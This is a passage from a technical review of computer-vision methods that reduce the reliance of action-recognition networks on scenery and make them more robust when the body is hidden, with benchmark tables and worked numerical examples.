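| None | 73.92 | 43.93 | 20.46 | 27.84 | 36.58 |
| Adversarial | 72.61 | 42.29 | 0.00 | 42.29 | 32.77 |
| Entropy | 71.57 | 46.02 | 2.97 | 44.30 | 38.40 |
| Adversarial and entropy | 72.22 | 46.81 | 0.49 | 46.72 | 41.13 |
| All three | 72.81 | 53.53 | 1.50 | 53.22 | 48.13 |

The adversarial loss alone raised contrasted accuracy by 14 points, even though the network got slightly worse at recognising moving people. Fioresi and colleagues explain that the network still learned to associate static cues with actions, but gave confident wrong answers on motionless clips. These errors raise contrasted accuracy because the metric requires a wrong answer on the still version.

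The entropy loss discourages confident wrong answers, but the combined loss is still lower when the network avoids the correct label. The adversarial and entropy losses worked best with weights of 1 and 4. With these weights and 51 labels, and ignoring the gradient penalty, equal probabilities give a total of ln(1/51) − 4 ln 51, or −19.7. If the network gives the correct label a probability of only 0.1 per cent and spreads the rest evenly, the total is −22.6, which is better because training minimises the loss. To single out the correct label in this way, the network has to recognise the action from the still frame.

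A SCUFO score below chance may be a sign of this. Guessing would score about 2 per cent on HMDB51, and a version of ALBAR that picks its still frames at random scored 0.42. But a network that gives every motionless clip the same label could also score close to zero if the test contains few videos of that action.

SCUBA accuracy is better evidence of progress because it requires correct answers. ALBAR's gain of almost 10 points on HMDB51 is substantial. On Kinetics-400, SCUBA accuracy rose only from 42.97 to 44.75 per cent, while SCUFO accuracy fell from 20.26 to 0.11 per cent. Contrasted accuracy rose by 19 points, nearly all because the network now failed on still clips. Accuracy on ARAS, the collection of real videos with rare scenes, rose from 57.57 to 59.79 per cent, a small benefit on unedited footage.

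### Mixing still frames into the training videos

StillMix, by Li and colleagues, changes the training videos instead of the loss:

1. A reference network learns to predict the action from one frame at a time. Without movement, it has to rely on static cues.
2. The program collects the frames that the reference network classifies most confidently, such as a view of a golf course.
3. While the main network trains, the program picks a frame from this collection at random, repeats it to make a motionless clip, and blends it into a training video.

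The blend is a weighted average of each pixel:

x′ = λx + (1 − λ) × still frame

Here x is the original video, x′ is the new one, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.6 and a pixel has brightness 200 in the video and 100 in the still frame, its new brightness is 160. The label stays the same, so a video of walking is still labeled "walking" after a golf course is blended into it. After many such mixtures, the golf course has appeared with all kinds of actions, so it is a poor clue to golf. Li and colleagues found that blending the labels as well made the method less effective.

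Choosing frames with the reference network helps modestly. On HMDB51, TSM's contrasted accuracy was 33.14 per cent with the most confidently classified frames, 31.21 with random frames and 29.17 with the least confidently classified. On UCF101, the three choices differed by about one percentage point. Li and colleagues think this is because the action is recognisable from so many individual UCF101 frames that a random selection includes plenty of them.

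They compared StillMix with other methods on Kinetics-400, using TSM:

| Training method | Ordinary videos (%) | ARAS (%) | SCUBA (%) | Cue-conflict test (%) | SCUFO (%) | Contrasted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.13 | 57.86 | 37.39 | 20.15 | 17.22 | 22.80 |
| Mixup | 71.33 | 58.05 | 40.81 | 23.48 | 17.53 | 25.98 |
| Background Erasing | 71.30 | 57.47 | 37.89 | 20.11 | 16.08 | 24.35 |
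| ActorCutMix | 71.07 | 57.09 | 40.42 | 21.41 | 16.29 | 26.52 |
| FAME | 71.13 | 57.47 | 40.91 | 24.41 | 18.34 | 25.63 |
| StillMix | 71.28 | 59.69 | 40.48 | 25.73 | 5.23 | 36.07 |

StillMix cut the SCUFO score from 17.22 to 5.23 per cent and left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. But it raised the SCUBA score by only 3 points, slightly less than Mixup, a general-purpose method that blends pairs of training examples. StillMix did best on the cue-conflict test and on ARAS. However, Li and colleagues ran each experiment on Kinetics only once, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance. StillMix had a much clearer advantage over Mixup on HMDB51, where they averaged three runs. It raised TSM's SCUBA score from 38.03 to 48.23 per cent, while Mixup raised it only to 39.76 per cent.

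Background Erasing also adds a still frame, but takes it from the same video, and it had little effect. One likely reason is that the frame shows scenery already associated with the label, so adding it does not weaken that association.

### Pasting actors into other scenes

ActorCutMix and FAME keep the actor and replace the surroundings. ActorCutMix, from *Learning Representational Invariances for Data-Efficient Action Recognition* (2021), finds the actor with a person detector. Detectors sometimes miss people or mark the wrong thing, so the method also softens the training labels to limit the harm from these errors.

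*Motion-aware Contrastive Video Representation Learning via Foreground-background Merging* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes FAME, a method that finds the foreground by its movement. FAME adds up how much each pixel changes from frame to frame, which mainly picks out the edges of moving objects. To fill in the rest of each object, it compares the colours in the half of the picture that changes most with those in the tenth that changes least. If a shade of red makes up 6 per cent of the first area and 1 per cent of the second, every pixel of that shade gets a foreground score of 6/(6 + 1), or 0.86. FAME keeps the highest-scoring pixels and replaces the rest with pixels from another video.

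Ding and colleagues designed FAME for contrastive learning, in which a network learns without labels by giving similar features to two clips from the same video. Two clips of a dive may show different movements but almost the same pool, so the network can use the pool to match them. FAME prevents this by changing the background of one clip.

Li and colleagues adapted FAME to training with labels. Each pair of figures in the next table gives the results before and after adding FAME. The last column, calculated from their published scores, shows the share of correctly classified SCUBA videos that the network also classified correctly in their motionless versions.

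| Dataset and network | SCUBA (%) | SCUFO (%) | SCUBA successes that needed no motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400, TSM | 37.39 / 40.91 | 17.22 / 18.34 | 39% / 37% |
| Kinetics-400, Swin-T | 41.74 / 48.79 | 18.17 / 21.27 | 38% / 38% |
| HMDB51, TSM | 38.03 / 47.19 | 19.23 / 22.33 | 42% / 40% |
| HMDB51, Swin-T | 43.93 / 51.40 | 20.46 / 26.92 | 37% / 42% |
| UCF101, TSM | 25.60 / 35.72 | 4.21 / 3.67 | 15% / 10% |
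| UCF101, Swin-T | 42.31 / 40.90 | 5.78 / 6.36 | 13% / 14% |

On Kinetics-400 and HMDB51, FAME improved SCUBA but also raised SCUFO. Li and colleagues conclude that part of the improvement comes from the network relying more on the actor's appearance. This is plausible because FAME preserves clothing and equipment along with the movement, and these cues become more useful when the scenery no longer predicts the label.

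However, a higher SCUFO score does not prove that a network uses appearance more. SCUFO clips also have unfamiliar backgrounds, so a network that handles new backgrounds better should recognise more of these clips even if its use of appearance has not increased. In most rows, the share of successes that needed no motion fell or hardly changed. It rose clearly only for Swin-T on HMDB51, from 37 to 42 per cent.

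ActorCutMix also gave mixed results. On UCF101, it raised Swin-T's SCUBA score from 42.31 to 58.61 per cent but worsened its SCUFO score from 5.78 to 11.92. With TSM on Kinetics-400, it improved both scores, although Li and colleagues write in their summary that ActorCutMix makes SCUFO worse.

### Using a second branch

A network can also process static information separately instead of removing it. *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki, 2025) trains a main branch on ordinary videos and a second branch with little or no access to movement over time. In one version, the second branch receives either shuffled frames or copies of a single frame. A loss pushes the features of the two branches towards statistical independence, so that the main branch learns what the second cannot. The full method also trains the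 main branch against a scene classifier, much as in the 2019 method.

The test used 32 Kinetics actions that people find hard to recognise from shuffled frames. An ordinary video transformer classified 80.9 per cent of these videos correctly. When a program erased the person and filled in the background, the model kept 77.0 per cent of that accuracy, so it still classified about 62 per cent of the videos correctly (0.770 × 80.9). With the shuffled-or-still version and the scene loss, the share it kept fell to 66.5 per cent, but accuracy on the original videos also fell, to 73.9 per cent.

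The loss of ordinary accuracy varied with the actions. On UCF101, the same method lowered the share of accuracy kept without the person from 69.2 to 60.9 per cent, with almost no change in ordinary accuracy. Independence between the branches also did not reliably predict success. On the Kinetics actions, the version with the most independent features still kept 73.5 per cent of its accuracy without the person.

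Zhou and colleagues fed the whole video to the network's first branch and the cut-out person to its second, then combined the features from both. In another version, the network learned how much weight to give the person and the background. They also tried doubling the training data by adding copies that show the person in front of an unrelated photograph.

| Network | Training data | Kinetics-50 (%) | Swapped background: person's action (%) | Swapped background: background's action (%) |
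|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole video only | ordinary | 49.93 | 9.62 | 23.42 |
| Whole video only | with new backgrounds | 46.56 | 14.73 | 14.41 |
| Person only | ordinary | 23.46 | 23.34 | 2.09 |
| Two branches, features added | ordinary | 52.15 | 12.76 | 20.36 |
| Two branches, features added | with new backgrounds | 39.72 | 24.27 | 7.65 |
| Learned weighting | ordinary | 52.03 | 12.80 | 19.64 |
| Learned weighting | with new backgrounds | 23.86 | 22.54 | 1.85 |

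Adding a second branch avoided the large drop in accuracy caused by showing the model only the person. It raised accuracy on ordinary videos by 2 points, although some of this gain may come from the larger network. But it reduced background errors by less than 4 points.

When the training videos were given new backgrounds, the network with learned weighting scored almost the same as the one that received only the person. It had probably learned to ignore the background, and its accuracy on ordinary videos fell by more than half. Letting a network learn how to weight person and background therefore does not guarantee a useful balance, because the balance depends on how often the background matches the action in the training videos.

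### Separating the verb from the object

RCORE, by Ahn and colleagues, trains networks that label a video with a verb and an object and tend to guess the verb from the object. It creates training examples of verb-object pairs missing from the data. To do this, it finds the areas of a video with the most movement and blends in the middle frame of another video that shows a different object. If the new frame has a weight of 0.4, the label becomes 60 per cent the original pair and 40 per cent the same verb with the new object. A further loss penalises the network unless it scores the new pair above similar, common pairs by a set margin.

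RCORE also makes verb prediction depend on frame order. It penalises the network if its representation of the verb stays similar when the frame features are reversed, or if it confidently predicts a verb when they are shuffled.

| Dataset and base network | New pairs: C2C (%) | New pairs: RCORE (%) | Familiar pairs: C2C (%) | Familiar pairs: RCORE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something, CLIP | 30.08 | 33.90 | 46.31 | 44.99 |
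| Something-Something, InternVideo2 | 39.53 | 43.98 | 51.50 | 50.20 |
| Kitchen videos, CLIP | 21.56 | 28.41 | 42.70 | 39.70 |
| Kitchen videos, InternVideo2 | 30.33 | 37.31 | 47.30 | 41.03 |

RCORE recognised new verb-object pairs better than C2C, the existing method, in every comparison, but it did worse on familiar ones. Both effects were larger on the kitchen videos, which cover only 7.5 per cent of the possible pairs. Some loss on familiar pairs is expected, because guessing the verb from the object works well for them.

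The improvement on new pairs came mainly from verbs. On Something-Something with CLIP, accuracy for verbs in new pairs rose from 54.36 to 59.00 per cent, while accuracy for objects hardly changed. When Ahn and colleagues used only the losses for frame order, accuracy on new pairs in their validation videos rose by 3.8 points. Using only the artificial pairs and their margin raised it by 3.1 points but lowered accuracy on familiar pairs by 4.2 points.

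### Removing appearance from the input

Optical flow contains no colour or texture, and with a fixed camera the background has almost no flow. A network that receives only flow therefore has less opportunity to rely on scenery. But flow takes time to compute, so Ding and colleagues used differences between frames for FAME instead. Using only flow also lowers accuracy on ordinary videos, as it did in the motion branch of the network that Peng and colleagues tested. Motion-based inputs can still contain static cues, such as a person's outline in optical flow or a skeleton pose that indicates the action.

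### Would these methods correct a rhythm shortcut?

Nearly all these methods target cues visible in a single frame, whereas rhythm is visible only across several frames. Their results do not measure reliance on rhythm, so the claims below are inferences from how the methods work.

StillMix leaves the rhythm of a video intact. If the brightness of a pixel varies as m + A sin(2πft), and the pixel has brightness s in the still frame, then after mixing it varies as

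λm + (1 − λ)s + λA sin(2πft)

Mixing in a still frame makes the swing smaller but leaves its frequency at f. With λ at 0.6, the power at that frequency falls to 36 per cent of its original value, and so does a threshold based on the clip's own spectrum, like the one Cutler and Davis used. Li and colleagues keep the original label for much the same reason: a still frame does not affect the pattern of motion.

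ALBAR would not penalise a rhythm rule either. A network that labels any rhythmic leg movement "walking" would find no rhythm in a motionless clip, so it could easily give the uncertain answer that the entropy loss rewards. ALBAR also assumes that no static information should be useful, as Fioresi and colleagues acknowledge, so it discourages the use of posture, which helps to distinguish a walker from a seated cyclist. This could increase a network's reliance on rhythm. StillMix might do the same if its reference network confidently recognises walkers from a frame in mid-stride, because it would then blend that posture into videos of other actions.

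Ding and colleagues fill the background with other videos, which may contain unrelated movement, because a network trained only on still backgrounds could learn to detect whether an area contains moving pixels. This is their reason for the design, not a finding about rhythm, but it shows how training that rewards motion could create a new shortcut. SCUBA could not reveal this shortcut because its backgrounds are also still, so only the actor moves.

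Some results suggest that debiasing can teach a network to distinguish between movements, not just detect them. The scene and person penalties improved accuracy on Diving48, where every video shows a moving diver and the network must identify the dive. StillMix raised TSM's accuracy on Something-Something V2 from 57.49 to 58.68 per cent. These gains are small and come from actions that mostly happen once, so they provide little evidence about walking, which is repetitive.

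RCORE comes closest to discouraging reliance on frequency alone. Reversing a signal leaves its power at each frequency unchanged, so a representation that contained only frequencies would be the same forwards and backwards. RCORE would penalise such a representation, but the network could satisfy this loss by also representing the direction of the leg swing while still relying on rhythm to classify the action. The loss for shuffled frames instead favours a rhythm detector, because shuffling destroys the rhythm and the detector would become uncertain, as the loss requires. Reversal is also a questionable training signal for walking, because a person walking backwards is still walking.

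A more direct remedy would apply the idea behind StillMix to rhythm, weakening its association with the label. The training videos would need to include correctly labelled cyclists and people marching in place, as well as walkers taking a first step or crossing uneven ground. A reference network given only the frequencies of the leg movement could find the cyclists that most resemble walkers. Unlike a penalty on rhythm itself, these examples would still let the network use rhythm together with posture and travel.

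## Which methods keep recognition working when the body is hidden?

Training can make a network less sensitive to occluders and better at using what remains visible, but it cannot recover what the camera never recorded. Most of the methods below work well when the test occlusion resembles the training occlusion, but they improve results on real obstructions much less.

### Practising with pasted objects

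The simplest method is to paste objects over the training videos and keep the labels. Grover and colleagues did this with four of the networks in their benchmark, using objects that covered 20 to 40 per cent of the frame and moved in a straight line. The test set with pasted objects, UCF-101-O, uses different, larger objects that never move in a straight line. Each pair of figures gives accuracy after ordinary training, then after training with occluders.

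| Network | UCF101 (%) | Synthetic occlusion (%) | Natural occlusion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2P1D | 88.3 / 83.0 | 48.9 / 71.4 | 49.3 / 37.5 |
| MViT | 93.5 / 92.7 | 81.9 / 84.3 | 64.3 / 59.7 |
| VideoMAE | 96.0 / 95.8 | 79.2 / 87.1 | 65.4 / 64.2 |
| MViTv2 | 96.5 / 95.7 | 83.5 / 88.3 | 66.3 / 65.3 |

All four networks improved on synthetic occlusion and got worse on natural occlusion. R2P1D got about 67 fewer of the 570 natural clips right, far too many to explain by chance. VideoMAE and MViTv2 each got only six or seven fewer right.

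Grover and colleagues explain that pasted objects change the training and test videos in the same way, while real occluders change videos differently. A network could learn to ignore sharp-edged cut-outs without learning to recognise an action behind a fence or a passer-by.

Two other explanations would also fit R2P1D's results. First, the training made the model somewhat worse at recognition in general, since its accuracy on ordinary UCF101 videos fell by 5.3 points. The researchers apparently pasted an object into every training video, which would have left it no clear UCF101 videos to learn from. Second, the model may have come to rely more on the typical scenery of UCF101, which clips from a new YouTube search may not share. Here too, the explanations are hard to separate because there are no unoccluded clips from that search.

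Modi and colleagues got a better result on real videos by training action-detection programs with occluding objects of various sizes, at random positions and with several kinds of movement. They scored the programs by v-mAP, which requires locating the person as well as recognizing the action.

| Program | Synthetic occlusion, without / with occluder training | Real occlusion, without / with occluder training |
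|---|---|---|
| MOC | 39.8 / 44.1 | 3.1 / 5.8 |
| YOWO | 31.2 / 44.9 | 7.6 / 9.0 |
| VCAPS with I3D | 42.2 / 49.9 | 9.9 / 10.8 |
| VCAPS with MViTv2 | 67.3 / 81.6 | 10.5 / 12.1 |

The gains on real videos are small, and the gain for VCAPS with MViTv2 is doubtful. Elsewhere in the paper, it scores 13.1 on real occlusion without occluder training, which would turn the gain into a loss. For the other programs, the results may differ from those of Grover and colleagues because of the wider range of training occluders. The choice of measure may also matter, since training with occluders could help a program find a half-hidden person without helping it name the action.

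The best model in the same study scored 32.3 points higher than the earlier detectors on synthetic occlusion (82.2 against 49.9) and 2.6 points higher on real occlusion (14.3 against 11.7). Besides occluder training, it uses MViTv2 instead of I3D as its backbone, the part of the network that extracts features, and adds token masking, which blacks out random patches of the video during training.

Nearly all of the gain on synthetic videos comes from the backbone. With MViTv2 and occluder training but no token masking, the model scored 81.6, which accounts for 31.7 of the 32.3 points gained. Token masking may matter more on real videos, where the model scored 12.1 without it.

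### Discounting the hidden region

If a wall covers a walker's legs, a network may treat the wall as evidence against walking. CTx-Net, which Grover and colleagues developed, tries to leave the covered region out of the decision:

1. A video transformer, MViT, turns the clip into a grid of features, which the program averages over time.
2. The program compares each feature with a set of cluster centres. Features near the same centre tend to come from similar simple movements, such as moving the hands up and down.
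3. A model of each action records which clusters to expect at each position in the picture.
4. Five occluder models, learned from random images unrelated to any action, offer another explanation for each position. Where an occluder model fits better, the position stops counting for or against an action.

These invented numbers show the effect. Each is the probability of the observed feature under one explanation.

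| Position | Walking | Standing | Occluder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Trunk | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Legs, behind a wall | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.2 |

Without the occluder model, the program multiplies the three values for each action. Walking gets 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.001, or 0.0002, and standing gets 0.0015, so the program answers "standing" because the wall looks slightly more like still legs. With the occluder model, both actions use 0.2 for the legs. Walking gets 0.04 and standing gets 0.03, so the program correctly answers "walking", but this answer depends entirely on the trunk.

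CTx-Net scored 67.4 per cent on natural occlusion, the highest result in the benchmark, but MViTv2 was only about six clips behind at 66.3 per cent. CTx-Net's own backbone, MViT, is a fairer comparison. CTx-Net raised MViT's accuracy from 64.3 to 67.4 per cent on natural occlusion and from 81.9 to 86.4 per cent on synthetic occlusion. The gain was largest for big moving occluders, where accuracy rose from 70.1 to 78.9 per cent. For static occluders of the same size, it rose from 80.2 to 82.2 per cent.

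The method helps some backbones more than others. With VideoMAE as its backbone, it raised accuracy on occluded Kinetics videos from 58.1 to 58.2 per cent but lowered accuracy on ordinary videos from 78.4 to 76.8 per cent.

Adding pasted objects to CTx-Net's training reduced its accuracy from 93.4 to 85.2 per cent on ordinary UCF101 videos and from 86.4 to 75.4 per cent on videos with synthetic occlusion. Grover and colleagues think the action models began to treat the occluders as an essential part of the actions, which would mean that training intended to make the network robust taught it a new spurious cue. They did not test this explanation.

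VCAPS separates people from occluders using capsules, groups of features that are each meant to represent one object. Modi and colleagues found that some capsules in the MViTv2 version responded to the actor and others to a chair or sofa in front, although this version was trained without occluders. Removing the capsules lowered its score on synthetic occlusion from 67.3 to 64.1. When a scene contained more objects than the network had capsules, one capsule could represent several objects.

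### Subtracting what the actor does not contribute

Zhou, Liu and colleagues, who built OccludeNet, changed the training loss instead. Their method, Causal Action Recognition (CAR), gives the network each clip together with an altered copy, made by outlining the actor with a segmentation program and manipulating that part of the video. For each action, it then calculates

corrected score = score for the clip − score for the altered copy

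Suppose a clip shows a cyclist on a park path, and the altered copy removes the cyclist. The network scores the original clip 3 for walking and 2 for cycling. It scores the empty path 2.5 for walking and 0.5 for cycling, because it associates paths with walkers. Subtracting the empty path's scores from the original scores leaves 0.5 for walking and 1.5 for cycling. This correction lowers the predicted probability of walking from 73 per cent to 27 per cent.

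Training adds a penalty for the difference between the two sets of probabilities:

loss = classification error + α × Σ P log(P/Y)

P is the original probability of each action, Y is the corrected probability, and α is the weight of the penalty. The sum is zero when P and Y agree and 0.46 in the example, so the penalty pushes the network towards the answer that the actor supports.

In these results, CAR improved accuracy slightly overall but did not make the model more robust to occlusion. It raised UniformerV2's accuracy from 85.13 to 85.50 per cent with the largest occluders and from 88.31 to 88.98 per cent on ordinary Kinetics-400 videos. The loss due to occlusion therefore grew slightly, from 3.18 to 3.48 points. On K-400-O, accuracy stayed at 57.75 per cent. The gains also depend on α. With α at 0.5 instead of 1, accuracy with the smallest occluders was 88.18 per cent, slightly below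 the 88.37 per cent from ordinary training.

Some results on real occlusion look better, but the test sets are small. On surveillance videos with static obstructions, X3D's accuracy rose from 20.75 to 28.30 per cent after ten rounds of training, which matches a rise from 11 to 15 correct answers out of 53. UniformerV2's gain on the same videos corresponds to one more correct answer.

### Spreading the decision over more joints

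A skeleton-based model that relies mostly on the right arm will fail when that arm is hidden, even if the rest of the body indicates the action. RA-GCN addresses this by running up to three graph networks side by side, so that each can specialise in different parts of the body.

In a graph convolutional network, information passes mainly between neighbouring joints, so a missing elbow can interrupt the path from the hand to the shoulder. Parts-Mamba, by Shen and colleagues, adds a component that processes the joints as a sequence while keeping a running memory. It processes each body part separately, then the whole body, in both directions, and combines the results. Information from a foot can therefore influence the description of a hand even if the joints between them are missing.

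| Model | Complete (%) | No right arm (%) | No hands (%) | No legs (%) | Half the frames blank (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA-GCN, one network | 85.8 | 54.0 | 66.8 | 82.4 | 34.0 |
| RA-GCN, two networks | 86.7 | 62.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 | 39.5 |
| RA-GCN, three networks | 87.3 | 59.4 | 74.2 | 83.2 | 38.5 |
| Parts-Mamba | 90.8 | 82.7 | 81.4 | 88.3 | 53.6 |

Adding a second network raised RA-GCN's accuracy in every column. Adding a third raised it when the hands were missing but lowered it when the right arm was missing. Parts-Mamba was more accurate throughout, but Shen and colleagues trained it with the same five body-part masks they used in the test, so its results for missing body parts do not measure its accuracy under unfamiliar occlusion.

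The blank-frame result is stronger evidence for the design. Parts-Mamba was trained only on complete recordings for that test, and it still beat two-network RA-GCN by 14 points. This version also scored higher than RA-GCN on complete recordings, at 92.4 per cent, which explains a small part of the lead.

However, Parts-Mamba did worse than MSFGCN, an earlier model for occluded skeletons, when the legs were missing on NTU RGB+D 120, a larger dataset with 120 actions. Parts-Mamba scored 79.4 per cent and MSFGCN scored 81.7 per cent.

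PartialVisGraph, a model by Dai and colleagues, uses information about which joints are visible. It combines evidence from groups of joints that need not be neighbours. To weight the joints, it adds log(v + ε) to each joint's score, where v is 1 for a visible joint and 0 for a hidden one, and ε is a tiny constant. It then takes the exponential of the scores, so the added term multiplies each joint's influence by v + ε. This removes nearly all the influence of hidden joints while leaving that of visible joints essentially unchanged.

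This method avoids the false signal in the example of the ankle behind the coat, where zeros replaced the missing positions. But the model needs input that identifies which joints are missing, so the method would fail if a pose program put a hidden ankle in the wrong place with high confidence.

### Training with missing hands

In *SocioGesture*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a gesture recogniser for a robot that greets people. The robot must distinguish seven classes, including beckoning, a stop signal and talking on the phone. The model takes 16 frames at a time, with 11 upper-body joints and 42 hand joints, so it never receives leg positions.

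During training, each intact recording has a copy without the hands, one arm or a random set of joints. The program replaces the missing positions with random noise and sets a confidence value for those joints to zero. The researchers tested every model on people who were not in its training data.

| Training | Complete (%) | Both hands missing (%) | One arm and hand missing (%) | Hands missing for part of the clip (%) |
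|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.6 | 31.8 | 28.3 | 90.5 |
| With damaged copies | 95.7 | 84.9 | 79.5 | 92.6 |

Accuracy with the hands masked rose by 53 points, while accuracy on complete recordings fell by less than one. Occlusion was simulated by masking joints in both training and testing, so the result does not show how well the method handles a real obstruction. The robot recognised 146 of 150 gestures in live trials with new people, but those trials did not test occlusion separately.

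Without the hands, the model trained with damaged copies still recognised 84.9 per cent of the gestures, so the remaining joints must contain enough information to identify at least that many. Missing information can therefore explain only a small part of the ordinary model's fall to 31.8 per cent. Either that model relied too heavily on the hands, or the noise that replaced them disrupted its predictions.

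A second experiment suggests that disturbance is part of the cause. On NTU RGB+D, a simplified model with ordinary training scored 49.3 per cent when an arm was missing. Adding the confidence value to its input lowered this to 27.9 per cent, although the same joints were missing. Presumably, the training data contained few joints with zero confidence, so the model had not learned to interpret that value. Training with damaged copies raised accuracy to 82.6 per cent without the confidence value and 81.9 per cent with it, while accuracy on complete recordings hardly changed.

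As another defence, the robot does nothing when the model's confidence is 0.7 or lower. In the live trials it behaved correctly 79.3 per cent of the time, mostly because it often held back. When it acted, it was right 98.3 per cent of the time. Fu and colleagues note that their system can defer in this way but cannot recover information missing from the input. When a person is behind a wall, "uncertain" may be a better answer than "walking" or "standing".

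### Filling in what the camera missed

Tracking programs can estimate where a person's hidden joints probably are. *Grounding Foundational Vision Models with 3D Human Poses for Robust Action Recognition* combines features from V-JEPA 2 with 24 joint positions from CoMotion, which tracks people in three dimensions through partial occlusion. The model takes 64 frames and adjusts the description from each source using the other.

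After training on UCF101, the combined model correctly classified 38.62 per cent of the naturally occluded clips in UCF-19-Y-OCC. V-JEPA 2 alone scored 31.83 per cent and the poses alone 6.20, barely better than guessing among 19 actions. But the combined model had a lower mean average precision than V-JEPA 2 alone, 54.10 against 58.48. This metric measures how well a model ranks the clips of each action above other clips. These scores may not be comparable with those of Grover and colleagues, who describe a smaller test set.

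The poses may have helped by adding body geometry that V-JEPA 2's features lacked, but the experiment has no unoccluded clips from the same source, so it does not show that the gain is specific to occlusion. Estimated poses could also mislead a classifier about walking. If a tracker has learned how legs usually move, it might fill in a regular stride for someone whose legs are behind a wall, and the classifier could respond to a rhythm that is not in the video. This is an inference from how such trackers work, and the paper does not test it.

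Repeated movements can also provide real evidence about a hidden limb. *Occluded Gait Recognition with Mixture of Experts* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses this repetition to identify people by their walk. Neighbouring frames suggest where a hidden leg is, and other strides show the same phase of the movement with the leg visible.

Their network, GaitMoE, first combines frames over several short spans, the longest of which covers nine frames. It then compares every moment in the recording with a set of learned movement patterns. For each pattern, it calculates

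summary = Σ wₜvₜ

Here vₜ describes the body at time t, and the weight wₜ is larger when that moment matches the pattern well. The weights add up to one. If a plant hides the leg during one forward swing but not during the next, the second swing can get most of the weight. The strides can differ in length because the network matches moments by similarity, not at a fixed interval.

Huang and colleagues report that their method identifies people better than earlier ones on four datasets, including their own, OccGait, in which 101 people walk with umbrellas or luggage, beside other people, and behind plants and chairs. Everyone in these recordings walks, so the results don't show whether the method can tell walking from cycling. The method also needs at least one clear view of each phase of the stride, so it could help with the row of columns discussed earlier, but not with a wall that hides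 the legs throughout.

### A shortcut removed or replaced?

A training video of a walker whose legs are hidden still has the label "walking". The model can reduce its loss by using any visible cue that predicts this label, whether the swing of the arms or the pavement. Occlusion training could therefore lead the model to rely on the scene instead of the legs.

Suppose that, when the legs are hidden, the pavement indicates the right label in 90 per cent of the training clips and the arm swing does in 80 per cent. A network that uses only one of these cues will make fewer errors with the pavement, both in training and on an occlusion test from the same dataset. In new places, where the pavement is right only half the time, a network that uses the pavement will score 50 per cent, while one that uses the arm swing will still score 80 per cent.

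R2P1D's results fit this pattern, since it improved on occluded UCF101 videos and got worse on clips from a new source, but they fit the other explanations equally well. Comparing the ordinary and occlusion-trained versions of R2P1D on SCUBA, the test with replaced backgrounds, would be a direct check. If occlusion training had taught the network to rely on scenery, the occlusion-trained version should lose more accuracy.

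None of the occlusion-training experiments described here includes such a check. Modi and colleagues tested MOC, YOWO and VCAPS with hidden actors and with a black background, but they report black-background results only for the existing programs, not for the versions trained with occluders.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues tested StillMix and FAME, two methods for reducing background bias, on occluded videos. With the largest occluders, the accuracy of a Swin transformer trained with StillMix fell from 57.63 to 51.63 per cent, so it kept 90 per cent of its original accuracy. UniformerV2 with ordinary training kept 96 per cent. The networks differ, and the comparison has no Swin transformer with ordinary training, so it does not show whether StillMix helped or hurt robustness to occlusion.

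Skeleton-based models cannot use scenery, so the gain in the gesture experiment must have come from the remaining joints. Joints that don't define an action can still be good evidence of it. For example, Dai and colleagues' model recognises a kick partly from the right arm, which the person lifts to keep their balance. The arm will usually move this way during a kick wherever the person is.

For models that take pixels as input, one possible remedy is to hide part of the body and replace the background in the same training clip. The background would then no longer predict the label, and the network would have to use the visible parts of the body. A drawback is that this would also discourage the network from using the background when it is the best evidence left.

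Training on occluded clips would only partly correct a network that relies on leg rhythm to recognise walking. Clips of walkers with hidden legs teach the network to recognise walking without that rhythm. But cyclists' legs also move rhythmically, so the network could still label every cyclist "walking" unless its training also included cyclists with their legs in view.
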